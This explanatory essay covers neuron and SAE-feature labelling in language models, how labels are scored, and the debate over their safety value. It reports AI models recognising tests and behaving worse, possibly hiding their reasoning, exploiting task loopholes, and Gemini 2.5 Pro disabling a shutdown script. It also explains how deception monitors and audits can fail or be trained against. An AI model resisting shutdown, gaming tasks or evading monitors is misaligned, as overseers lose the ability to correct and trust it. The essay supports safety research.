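# Neuron explanations and AI safety: whether labelling neurons helps, and how proposed explanations can be scored

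## What a neuron explanation is and how one is written

A neuron explanation, also called a label, is a short description in ordinary language of what one small part of a neural network responds to. Two real examples are "days of the week" and "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". The part is usually a neuron, a unit that outputs a single number for each piece of input, and the explanation should help a reader learn which inputs make that number high. People wrote the earliest explanations by looking at example inputs. Since 2023, large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, have written most of them.

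The work belongs to interpretability research, which tries to find out how a network reaches its outputs by looking inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, adjusting them until the outputs are good, but it produces no explanation of what the numbers do. OpenAI gave a safety reason for wanting such an explanation when it published its own neuron labels in 2023, saying that it might be hard to detect from a model's outputs alone whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Researchers disagree about how much neuron labels help with that, and much of the disagreement is about how people write and score the labels.

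### Tokens, layers, neurons and activations

A language model reads text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, splits "Einstein" into "E" and "instein" and "magenta" into "mag" and "enta", as shown by examples in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). A neuron can therefore fire on only part of a word.

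The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of computing stages called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Units in different layers detect different things. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found that units in image-classifying networks detected mostly colours and textures in the first two layers, and more objects and parts of objects by the fifth.

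*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in a language model as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token's list of numbers separately. The neuron multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation on the token, a = act(w · h), where h is the incoming list and w is the neuron's weights. In one image network trained to recognise places, for example, unit 13 has a high activation on table lamps.

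A neuron "fires" when its activation is high, but "high" has no agreed meaning. Feldhus and Kopf count any activation above zero. Bau and colleagues counted only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations across their whole image collection. The same neuron can therefore fire on a large share of inputs under the first definition and on almost none under the second. When two studies seem to disagree about how well a label fits, they may be using different definitions.

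### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons have no single meaning to describe. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things: *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) includes one from an image network that fires on dog faces and on cupcakes. (The automatic label for it missed the cupcakes.)

The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and must represent six concepts. Four neurons form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair: "cat" switches on neurons 1 and 2, "tax" switches on 1 and 3, "violin" switches on 2 and 4, and so on. Each neuron then belongs to three pairs, so anyone who examines only neuron 1 will see it fire on three unrelated concepts.

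The concepts can still be recovered from combinations of neurons. If each neuron's activation is 1 when on and 0 when off, the activations of neurons 1 and 2 add up to 2 when "cat" is present and to at most 1 when any other single concept is. A weighted combination of neurons like this one is called a direction, and it has an activation just as a neuron does. The scheme fails if concepts appear together too often. For example, a sentence containing both "tax" and "violin" switches on all four neurons, so the "cat" direction has an activation of 2 even though "cat" is absent.

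In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions, of which only a few are active on any given token:

layer's activations ≈ f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + f₃ · d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the amount of that direction present, usually zero. Each direction with its amount is an SAE feature, and there are typically far more features than neurons. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such units, lists a feature in Google's Gemma 3 model that GPT-5 labelled "mentions of Illinois-specific geography and civic identifiers".

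*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in a network that yields one number per input, such as a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. The method below works for any unit.

### Writing the explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work on language models follows. An explainer writes descriptions of the units in a subject model. In this paper, the subject was GPT-2 XL and the explainer was the much larger GPT-4.

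Researchers first run the subject model over a large collection of texts and record the unit's activation on every token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that OpenAI used 50,000 texts. The researchers then select the texts on which the unit fires most strongly, which in OpenAI's case were the top 20.

Next they lay these texts out for the explainer. EleutherAI, a research group that has built its own version of the method, describes a format in which each token has its own line, followed by a tab and the activation. Bills and colleagues rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10, which loses some detail, as Feldhus and Kopf point out. The sentence "The film opened in 2001" might be given to the explainer as five lines, with a 0 beside each of the first four words and a 9 beside "2001". After twenty texts with high numbers beside years, the pattern is fairly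 easy to spot. Finally, the researchers ask the explainer for a short description of what the neuron fires on.

The explainer can also be a person who looks at the same highlighted texts. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's, and that more capable explainers scored higher on average. A machine can, however, explain many more neurons than a person can. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 using Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

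The explainer is given only the strongest texts because neurons fire rarely, so a random handful of texts would show mostly zero activations. OpenAI found that strong examples gave better explanations than random ones. But strong examples alone can lead to a label that is too narrow or too broad. Suppose a neuron's twenty strongest texts are all about football, while its weaker activations come from any team sport. "Football" will fit every example the explainer was given, but it is too narrow. The same label can just as easily be too broad, if the neuron fires only on football scores and the explainer was given no football articles on which the neuron didn't fire.

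OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them and had GPT-4 revise the explanation, which raised the scores. The data that OpenAI released for each neuron also include random texts and samples from several levels of activation, so others can examine more than the neuron's strongest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for explanations that hold across more of the contexts in which a unit is active.

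Researchers then score the written label in two further steps, simulation and comparison. Another model, the simulator, reads only the explanation and predicts the unit's activations on a text. The researchers then compare these predictions with the real activations.

### What a label claims

An explanation written this way describes what comes before the neuron fires, but not what the firing does to the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" would be a correct label in both cases. Telling them apart requires an intervention test, in which researchers change the neuron's activation and observe the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues think an ideal account of a neuron would cover both its inputs and its effects,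 possibly with two different explanations.

Even the claim about inputs has to be made precise before anyone can check it. Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as standing for a set of strings, and as claiming that the neuron fires on all of those strings and on no others. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also for "the year before 2002" and endless other phrases, so a tester can only check a finite sample. The English wording can also be ambiguous about which strings belong to the set. "Between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003, for example. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, and remarked that explanations often need explanations of their own.

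"All and only" gives two ways of being wrong. A label can fit inputs on which the neuron stays quiet, or it can leave out inputs on which the neuron fires. Precision and recall measure these separately:

- Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires.
- Recall is the share of the inputs on which the neuron fires that fit the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate precision and recall with an imaginary "pet neuron" and six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. They compare four labels for it, including "dog" and "animal". "Dog" fits two pictures, and the neuron fires on both, so its precision is 2/2 = 1. But the neuron fires on three pictures and "dog" fits only two of them, so its recall is 2/3. "Animal" fits all six pictures, including the three on which the neuron fires,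 so its recall is 3/3 = 1 and its precision is 3/6 = 0.5.

| Label | Pictures it fits | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | undefined |

Neither precision nor recall alone identifies "pet" as the best label. Precision is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because a label that is too narrow loses no precision, and recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. "Dog" has an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8, and only "pet" reaches 1.

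Intersection over union (IoU) is closely related to F1. It is the number of inputs that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either. For "dog" it is 2/3. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank any set of labels in the same order. They also warn that some studies treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, rather than the label as a prediction about the neuron. This swaps the names "precision" and "recall" but doesn't change F1.

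Correlation needs no cut-off between firing and not firing. It measures how closely the activations and the label's predictions rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement. To calculate it, one multiplies each activation's difference from the average activation by the matching prediction's difference from the average prediction, averages these products over all inputs, and divides by the product of the two standard deviations. The table's last column shows the result when firing and fitting the label each count as 1, and not firing and not fitting count as 0. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because that label predicts the same thing for every picture, so the standard deviation of its predictions is zero.

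F1 and correlation can favour different labels when activations vary in strength. Suppose the pet neuron's activation is 9 for each dog, 3 for the cat and 0 for the others. If anything above zero counts as firing, F1 is unchanged and "pet" still scores highest. But correlation is now higher for "dog" (0.96) than for "pet" (0.87), because the dogs account for most of the activation. I doubt either label is simply the right one, since the choice depends on whether the label should explain the weak response to cats.

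### A short history

Network Dissection (2017) labelled units in image networks with concepts from a fixed list, so it could never return a concept missing from that list. Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people or software had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They ran a network on these images and used intersection over union to measure how closely the regions where each unit fired matched each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this overlap exceeded 0.04, and the best-matching concept became the unit's label. Among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer of one network but only 37% in the first.

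MILAN, the system that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced in 2022, removed the list. Its makers showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated each of about 20,000 neurons, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each neuron. Models trained on these answers could then write free descriptions for new neurons, such as one that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. To choose among candidate descriptions d for a set of image regions E, MILAN looks for a high value of

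log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The first term rewards a description that people would probably give for these particular regions. The second penalises a description that people would probably give for any neuron, which stops the system from producing "objects" every time. MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones better than Network Dissection's did on all four networks compared, but some were still badly wrong, such as one that described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

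Researchers then began using language models to write explanations. On May 9, 2023, Bills and colleagues published their method, and OpenAI released explanations, which it described as imperfect, for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The older practice of having people inspect neurons one at a time could not have covered a network of that size.

In July 2023 Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code. He soon added a game in which volunteers proposed explanations. He closed the game in early 2024 and rebuilt the site as a set of tools for researchers (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). By March 2025 it held more than 50 million explanations across 11 models.

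By then much of the field had moved from neurons to SAE features, hoping that each feature would have a single meaning. Of the sixteen studies that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate, ten describe SAE features and four describe neurons (two do both). Researchers kept almost the same method for writing explanations, and some of the same vocabulary. For example, on Neuronpedia, GPT-5 mini's label for one SAE feature in Gemma 3 begins "This neuron detects mentions of the United States".

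## The case that explanation tools can help make AI safer

Supporters of neuron explanations argue that ordinary testing can miss deception. A developer can give a model thousands of questions and read the answers, but a deceptive model would probably give reassuring answers too. This is why OpenAI wanted evidence from inside the network in 2023. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He thinks their answers would tell you something, but not enough to rely on.

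Later evidence supports this worry. According to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the Anthropic model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested during some pre-release safety checks. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internals to make it treat an evaluation as real use, it behaved worse. So a good test result may only show how a model behaves in tests.

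Developers can also get evidence from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* (2026).

Amodei argues that someone who understood a model's internals could, in principle, work out what it would do in a situation that nobody can stage. He gives the example of a watch that ticks normally but has a worn part, which a person can find only by opening the case. Neuron labels supply only some of this understanding, because they describe individual parts of a model more than how those parts affect one another. Anthropic has treated labelling as one step in the work. It found more than 30 million features in its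 Claude 3 Sonnet model, used an AI system to label them, and then began tracing how groups of features work together.

Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, accepts that advanced AI might turn out friendly without explanation tools, as some people expect, but sees no benefit in assuming it will.

### Using AI to keep up with AI

Models can have too many features for people to label by hand. At one minute per feature, labelling 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. OpenAI presented its automated method as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It argued that better AI models would also write better explanations, so the labels would improve as the models that needed checking became more capable.

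There is some evidence for this. OpenAI's best explainer in 2023 wrote worse labels than people did. A year later, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* (2024), Jacob Steinhardt reported that his own group's system wrote descriptions at or slightly above human quality, using open models with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Progress had therefore come from better methods as well as larger explainers. More recent systems also use AI to check labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes groups of AI agents that write labels, verify them and look for deceptive explanations.

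Whether explainers keep pace also depends on how quickly subject models get harder to explain. OpenAI found that its technique worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now expects larger models to be easier to explain. He argues that they learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each neuron someone understands limits what the neurons connected to it could mean.

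Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

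OpenAI's 2023 project counted only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. That is still a large increase on the same model, though some of it may come from a looser standard for what counts as interpretable.

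Supporters also disagree about who should own the tools. Transluce, the non-profit laboratory that Steinhardt co-founded, argues that AI companies have a commercial interest in finding their own models safe. It therefore wants open tools that outsiders can inspect and use to check the companies' conclusions.

### The argument for volunteers

When Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia's game, he hoped it would improve people's understanding of AI models and interest the public in AI safety. He designed it for players with no technical knowledge, and imagined companies uploading each new version of a model for players to explain.

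The most direct benefit would be more and better labels. Players wrote over 3,000 explanations during the trial period, and more than half scored higher than GPT-4's. These explanations could also serve as training data. Commenters on the launch announcement suggested training explainers on them, as was done with MILAN for image networks, and Lin planned to train a model to score explanations.

One commenter compared Neuronpedia to Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, and hoped it would have similar success in using the intelligence of large numbers of people. The comparison is encouraging about what amateurs can do, but biologists can check a proposed protein shape against laboratory measurements, whereas Lin acknowledged that a neuron puzzle has no "right answer".

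If Steinhardt's results hold up, there is less need for volunteers to write ordinary labels, though people may still be useful where automatic labels fail. Lin also hoped that the game would get thousands of players interested in AI safety and that some would change careers to work on it, which could happen even if their labels were mediocre. The game closed before anyone could tell whether this would work on a large scale.

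### From a label to a safer model

Suppose a tool labels a unit "the speaker is saying something they know to be false". For that label to make a model safer, up to five claims have to be true:

- **The label is accurate.** The unit fires on knowing falsehoods and on little else.
- **The unit has a role that words can describe.** Some short phrase covers what it does, whether or not the explainer has found that phrase.
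- **The role affects behaviour.** Changing the unit's activation changes whether the model lies.
- **Dangerous behaviour shows up in labelled units.** When the model lies to a user, this unit or another labelled one fires.
- **Someone can act on what is found.** A developer can retrain the model, block the answer or delay the release.

The supporters' arguments concern different parts of this chain. Better explainers make labels more accurate, but they can't supply a short phrase for a unit that no short phrase describes. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. Cammarata's figures are evidence that most neurons have a role someone can describe, but not that those roles matter to the model's behaviour.

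Showing that a feature affects a model's behaviour requires intervening on it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, its model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But a convincing label doesn't guarantee such an effect. Huang and colleagues found little or no causal effect for even the most confident of OpenAI's 2023 labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) criticises most labelling tools for attaching a description without testing it. The paper's system writes pairs of closely matched prompts, checks whether the label predicts which will activate the unit, revises the label where it fails, and can then intervene on the unit.

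The claim that danger will show up in labelled units is harder to support. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3% of the total, and nobody knows whether the dangerous ones are among them.

There is better evidence that people can act on what they find. Anthropic had one team put a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

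### What each use requires

People use labels in at least four ways, and few of these need the whole chain. In a search, a researcher looks through the labels for units worth studying. In an audit, people examine a model for hidden problems, usually before its release. In monitoring, software watches chosen units while the model is in use and raises an alarm when they fire. In editing, a developer changes a unit's activation to change the model's behaviour.

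| Claim | Search | Audit | Monitoring | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is accurate | Roughly | Roughly, if auditors check each lead | Yes, on everything the model processes | Roughly, since the edit is itself a test |
| Words can describe the role | For the units sought | For the units that matter | For the units watched | Enough to choose a unit |
| The role affects behaviour | Not needed | Needed to explain a cause | Not needed if the unit fires reliably | Essential |
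| Danger shows up in labelled units | In at least one | In one to find a flaw, in all to clear a model | Every time it occurs | In the units edited |
| Someone can act | By investigating | By retraining or delaying release | By stepping in quickly | By editing without much other damage |

Auditors looking for a flaw need only one good lead, which they can confirm by other means. *LINE* (2026), for example, presents its labelling method for image networks as a way to audit them and reveal their biases. Declaring a model free of deception requires more, because auditors would also need to know that any deceptive behaviour would show up in the labelled units.

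An audit also loses its value if developers train the model to pass it. Amodei says that developers should treat interpretability results like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train on them. If a developer trains a model until its "deception" unit stops activating, the model may have learned to deceive without using that unit. The open tools that Transluce wants could make this problem worse, because anyone who can inspect a test can also train against it. A commenter on Transluce's founding letter raised much the same objection.

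Editing appeals to people who want to repair a model as well as diagnose it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the early hope that researchers could find the parts responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them. The Golden Gate Bridge example shows that an edit can have a strong effect, even in conversations where nobody wants it. Edits can also make a model less safe. In a test of the agent system described above, an intervention stopped a model from refusing a safety-sensitive prompt.

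### Why search tolerates more mistakes than monitoring

A wrong label costs a searcher a little time. Suppose a researcher searches for "deception" and gets 50 units, of which 30 have misleading labels. The researcher can read the texts on which each unit fires, discard the 30 and study the other 20. Some relevant units will be missing because their labels never mention deception, but the search can still succeed without them. (For the same reason, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model is safe.)

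Transluce wants to let users search for moments when features related to deception are active but the output shows no deception. This search would be useful even if most results were false leads, as long as someone checked them.

A monitor that relies on a unit's label applies any mistake in that label to every conversation. Suppose a model deceives the user in 100 of a service's million daily conversations. A unit labelled "deceiving the user" fires in 90 of those 100, and also in 1% of the 999,900 honest ones. The monitor then raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Treating each conversation as one input, the label has a precision of 0.9 but a recall of 0.009. For about half the alarms to be real, the unit could fire in only 0.01% of honest conversations.

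The label may also become less accurate once the model is in use. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation without the mechanism behind it. Someone using the label to search for texts can notice such a failure while reading them, but an automatic monitor will keep raising false alarms or missing real cases until somebody checks it.

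The false alarms are manageable if an alarm only sends a conversation for a second check. In this example, that check would cover about 1% of the traffic and still receive 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations. It can't catch the ten that raised no alarm, and a better label for the same unit wouldn't catch them either. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In the Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A monitor that flags neurons with alarming labels would miss this plan because neither label is alarming.

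## The case that explaining neurons does little for safety

When Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia's game in 2023, he listed ten ways it might fail, though he thought none of them insurmountable. Three concerned the labels themselves:

- Neurons might be the wrong unit, and the site might be unable to adapt to the right one.
- Even the best human explanations might not be good.
- The scoring method might be bad and impossible to improve.

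Six of Lin's worries were practical: too few people might care about AI safety, players might get bored, the software might have bugs, the money might run out, AI companies might use copyright claims to shut the site down, and spam or abusive users might overwhelm it. Lin's last worry was that the project would be too slow to stop misaligned AI.

Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day at first and later to ten. At that price, scoring one explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would have cost about $74,000.

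Other critics share Lin's worries about units, scoring and speed, and have added several of their own. Some of their arguments are only about labels, while others are about interpretability as a whole and would apply even if every label were accurate.

### Neurons may be the wrong unit

Neel Nanda, commenting on Lin's announcement, said that the core problem was superposition, which leaves many neurons with no single correct label. He called this "pretty insurmountable", though he didn't think it doomed the website, and he suggested a button for reporting that a neuron was a "polysemantic mess". Lin considered encouraging players to join meanings with "or", as in "cat or tomato or purple". Such a label can be accurate, but it isn't much use for monitoring a model for lying, for example, because somebody has to check which of the meanings activated the neuron.

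Another commenter thought many neurons would be impossible to interpret until someone worked out what they read from earlier layers and pass on to later ones. The first neuron the commenter saw in the game was automatically labelled "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings". The label clearly didn't fit, but the commenter couldn't think of a better one.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that superposition rules out checking a model neuron by neuron. One would have to examine sets of neurons, or every direction, and there are far too many to check. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which form about 20 million pairs and 44 billion groups of three.

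The best reply is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) picks out a limited number of directions to label, so nobody has to check every combination. Lin took this approach when he rebuilt Neuronpedia around SAE features. Charbel-Raphaël later wrote that SAEs were the main reason he had become more optimistic about interpretability, although he still saw big problems with them. The objection is therefore strong against OpenAI's 2023 labels but weaker against labels in general.

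### A label describes a correlation

OpenAI itself warned that a label can fail on unfamiliar text because it leaves out the mechanism, and this warning applies to any unit. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons. When they switched to another collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences.

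Hendrycks and Hiscott think explanations will tend to fail where failure matters most, because a short description keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, and systems often become dangerous in unusual cases. They also point out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, they say, the model could probably have been far smaller.

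The argument from size is about explaining a whole model briefly, so it is weaker against a large collection of labels. Thirty million labels of 50 characters each would take up 1.5 gigabytes, which a person could search but not read in full. The point about exceptions still applies to each label separately.

OpenAI hoped to deal with bad labels by having models form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher would. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues, gives a more general reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. Researchers can rerun a network on as many new texts as they like to see where a label fails. They can still miss failures on texts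 nobody thought to try, but tests of a model's outputs have the same gap.

### Ordinary language is vague

Huang and colleagues doubt that English is precise enough for technical decisions. One of OpenAI's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether that neuron also fires on question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One of these is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

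A label's score can depend on how the label is interpreted. Suppose a neuron fires only on full stops, and a tester tries it on six full stops, two question marks and two exclamation marks. If the label is taken to mean only full stops, its precision is 6/6 = 1. If it is taken to mean all sentence-ending punctuation, precision falls to 6/10 = 0.6. Recall is 1 in both cases.

A vague label can also hide differences between neurons. Huang and colleagues give the example of "numerical values", which could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that compares two numbers. A developer who wanted to edit how the model compares numbers would need to tell the two neurons apart.

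Someone who is unsure what a neuron label means can't ask, as they could in a conversation, because an AI model wrote the label once and a website stored it. Huang and colleagues consider having explainers write in a restricted form of English with fewer ambiguities, but readers would then need training to understand it. If they need training anyway, an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better.

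Some labels would be easy to make precise. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might mean words that start with "an", or it might include other negative prefixes such as "un" and "non". A regular expression, a notation for exact patterns of characters, would remove the ambiguity. Huang and colleagues already used regular expressions to check labels about spelling, and one early Neuronpedia player guessed that many neurons were effectively regular expressions.

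Formal languages help much less with the concepts that matter most for safety. A short program can check whether a word begins with "an", but nobody knows how to write one that detects whether a speaker is lying. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that English is intuitive and expressive, and that OpenAI's labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses.

Charbel-Raphaël complained in the essay that researchers still had no clear definition of a "feature". A commenter replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy concepts too, yet biologists have learned a great deal by using them. This is a good defence of vague labels in research, where later work can sharpen them, but it is less convincing for monitoring, because software needs a definite answer every time. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing each label with borderline inputs, marked to show which ones it covers.

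### Dangerous behaviour may not have a dangerous part

Even an accurate and precise label for every unit might not show whether a model is dangerous. Nanda uses the term "enumerative safety" for the idea of listing all of a model's features and inspecting them for dangerous ones. Charbel-Raphaël thinks this plan is "doomed from the start", mainly because features aren't good or bad in themselves. A unit that detects guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises them.

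The same applies to more abstract abilities. A model's awareness of its own situation probably depends on features for the date, its location and what its users need. Each of these is harmless by itself, and removing them would make the model less useful. Charbel-Raphaël also points out that some of a system's reasoning can happen outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, the steps are in the recipe book, and a search of the model's features may find only a tendency to follow recipes.

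There may not even be a deceptive plan to find. Charbel-Raphaël quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who argues that a model could behave well under supervision without yet having planned what it would do given a chance to seize power. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for being in a jungle.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its labels left out how neurons work together, and said it eventually wanted to explain entire circuits, the groups of parts that jointly produce a behaviour. Leo Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's neuron paper, still defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he reports progress towards circuits that are simpler and still faithful to what the model does. But if safety depends on understanding circuits, labelling neurons is at most a first step.

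Other defenders think single features can reveal more than Charbel-Raphaël allows. In 2025 a commenter on his essay cited OpenAI's research on a version of GPT-4o that exploited loopholes in its tasks. The model showed no misalignment on the researchers' main test, but an SAE feature for a "toxic persona" was more active in it than in ordinary GPT-4o. Supporters hope for this sort of warning, but enumerative safety would need every dangerous tendency to have its own feature.

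### A wrong label can give false assurance

Huang and colleagues warn that intuitive but wrong explanations would do serious damage if people relied on them for safety assessments. Charbel-Raphaël describes how easily an explanation can mislead. He once spent five hours studying a mechanism in language models and came away feeling that he understood far more than he did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott illustrate the danger with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values, so they can't have been showing what the model had learned, even though the highlighted regions often look sensible. Neuron labels, like saliency maps, can be convincing for reasons that have little to do with the model.

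False assurance can also come from a search that finds nothing. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive, and an auditor searching the labels finds evidence of deception in 30% of the deceptive models and none of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, the search finds nothing in all 900 honest models and 70 of the deceptive ones. A model that passes therefore still has about a 7% chance (70/970) of being deceptive. The search has reduced the risk by less than a third, but an auditor who believed the labels were complete would think it had removed the risk.

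Newer tools may make this worse. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises systems that turn a model's activations directly into prose, because such a system may make up the thought it is supposed to monitor, and nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the explanation.

One reply is that people can test explanations before relying on them. Huang and colleagues ask only that people know the error rates of OpenAI's labels before making decisions based on them; they don't tell people to stop using the labels. Researchers can also run a labelling method on a network with random weights. If the labels look just as good as those for a trained network, their plausibility is no evidence that the method works.

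### The effort could go elsewhere

Many critics accept that interpretability might eventually help, but think other work would help more or sooner. Charbel-Raphaël reports that in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability. He would rather see more people working on AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to keep models reasoning in readable English. An organiser of ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, so their subjects were weak evidence of what researchers would go on to work on.

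Two of his arguments are about interpretability as a whole. He points out that people understand nuclear weapons very well, yet the weapons are still dangerous. He also worries that interpretability helps developers build more powerful AI. His example is that the discovery of induction heads (components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen in a text) led to better model designs. Potts cites the same discovery as a success for the field. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether making AI more capable is good or bad.

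Charbel-Raphaël uses the field's record to argue against labels in particular. Researchers had been labelling neurons in image networks for years, with methods such as Network Dissection and MILAN, and he saw no sign that this had changed how anyone made vision systems safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott extend the criticism to all attempts to explain models through their individual parts, and describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent". They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

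In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had worked on explaining models through their parts, publicly changed its approach. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task on which researchers can measure progress towards a safety goal, then trying the simplest methods first.

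The team's own example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never needed to look inside the network.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring how closely they reproduced a model's activations. It now thinks it learned little from these measurements about whether SAEs were useful, and it has cut back the work. It still calls SAEs a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for. Labels are most useful for that kind of search, so the team's decision is stronger evidence that past investment was too large than that labelling doesn't help.

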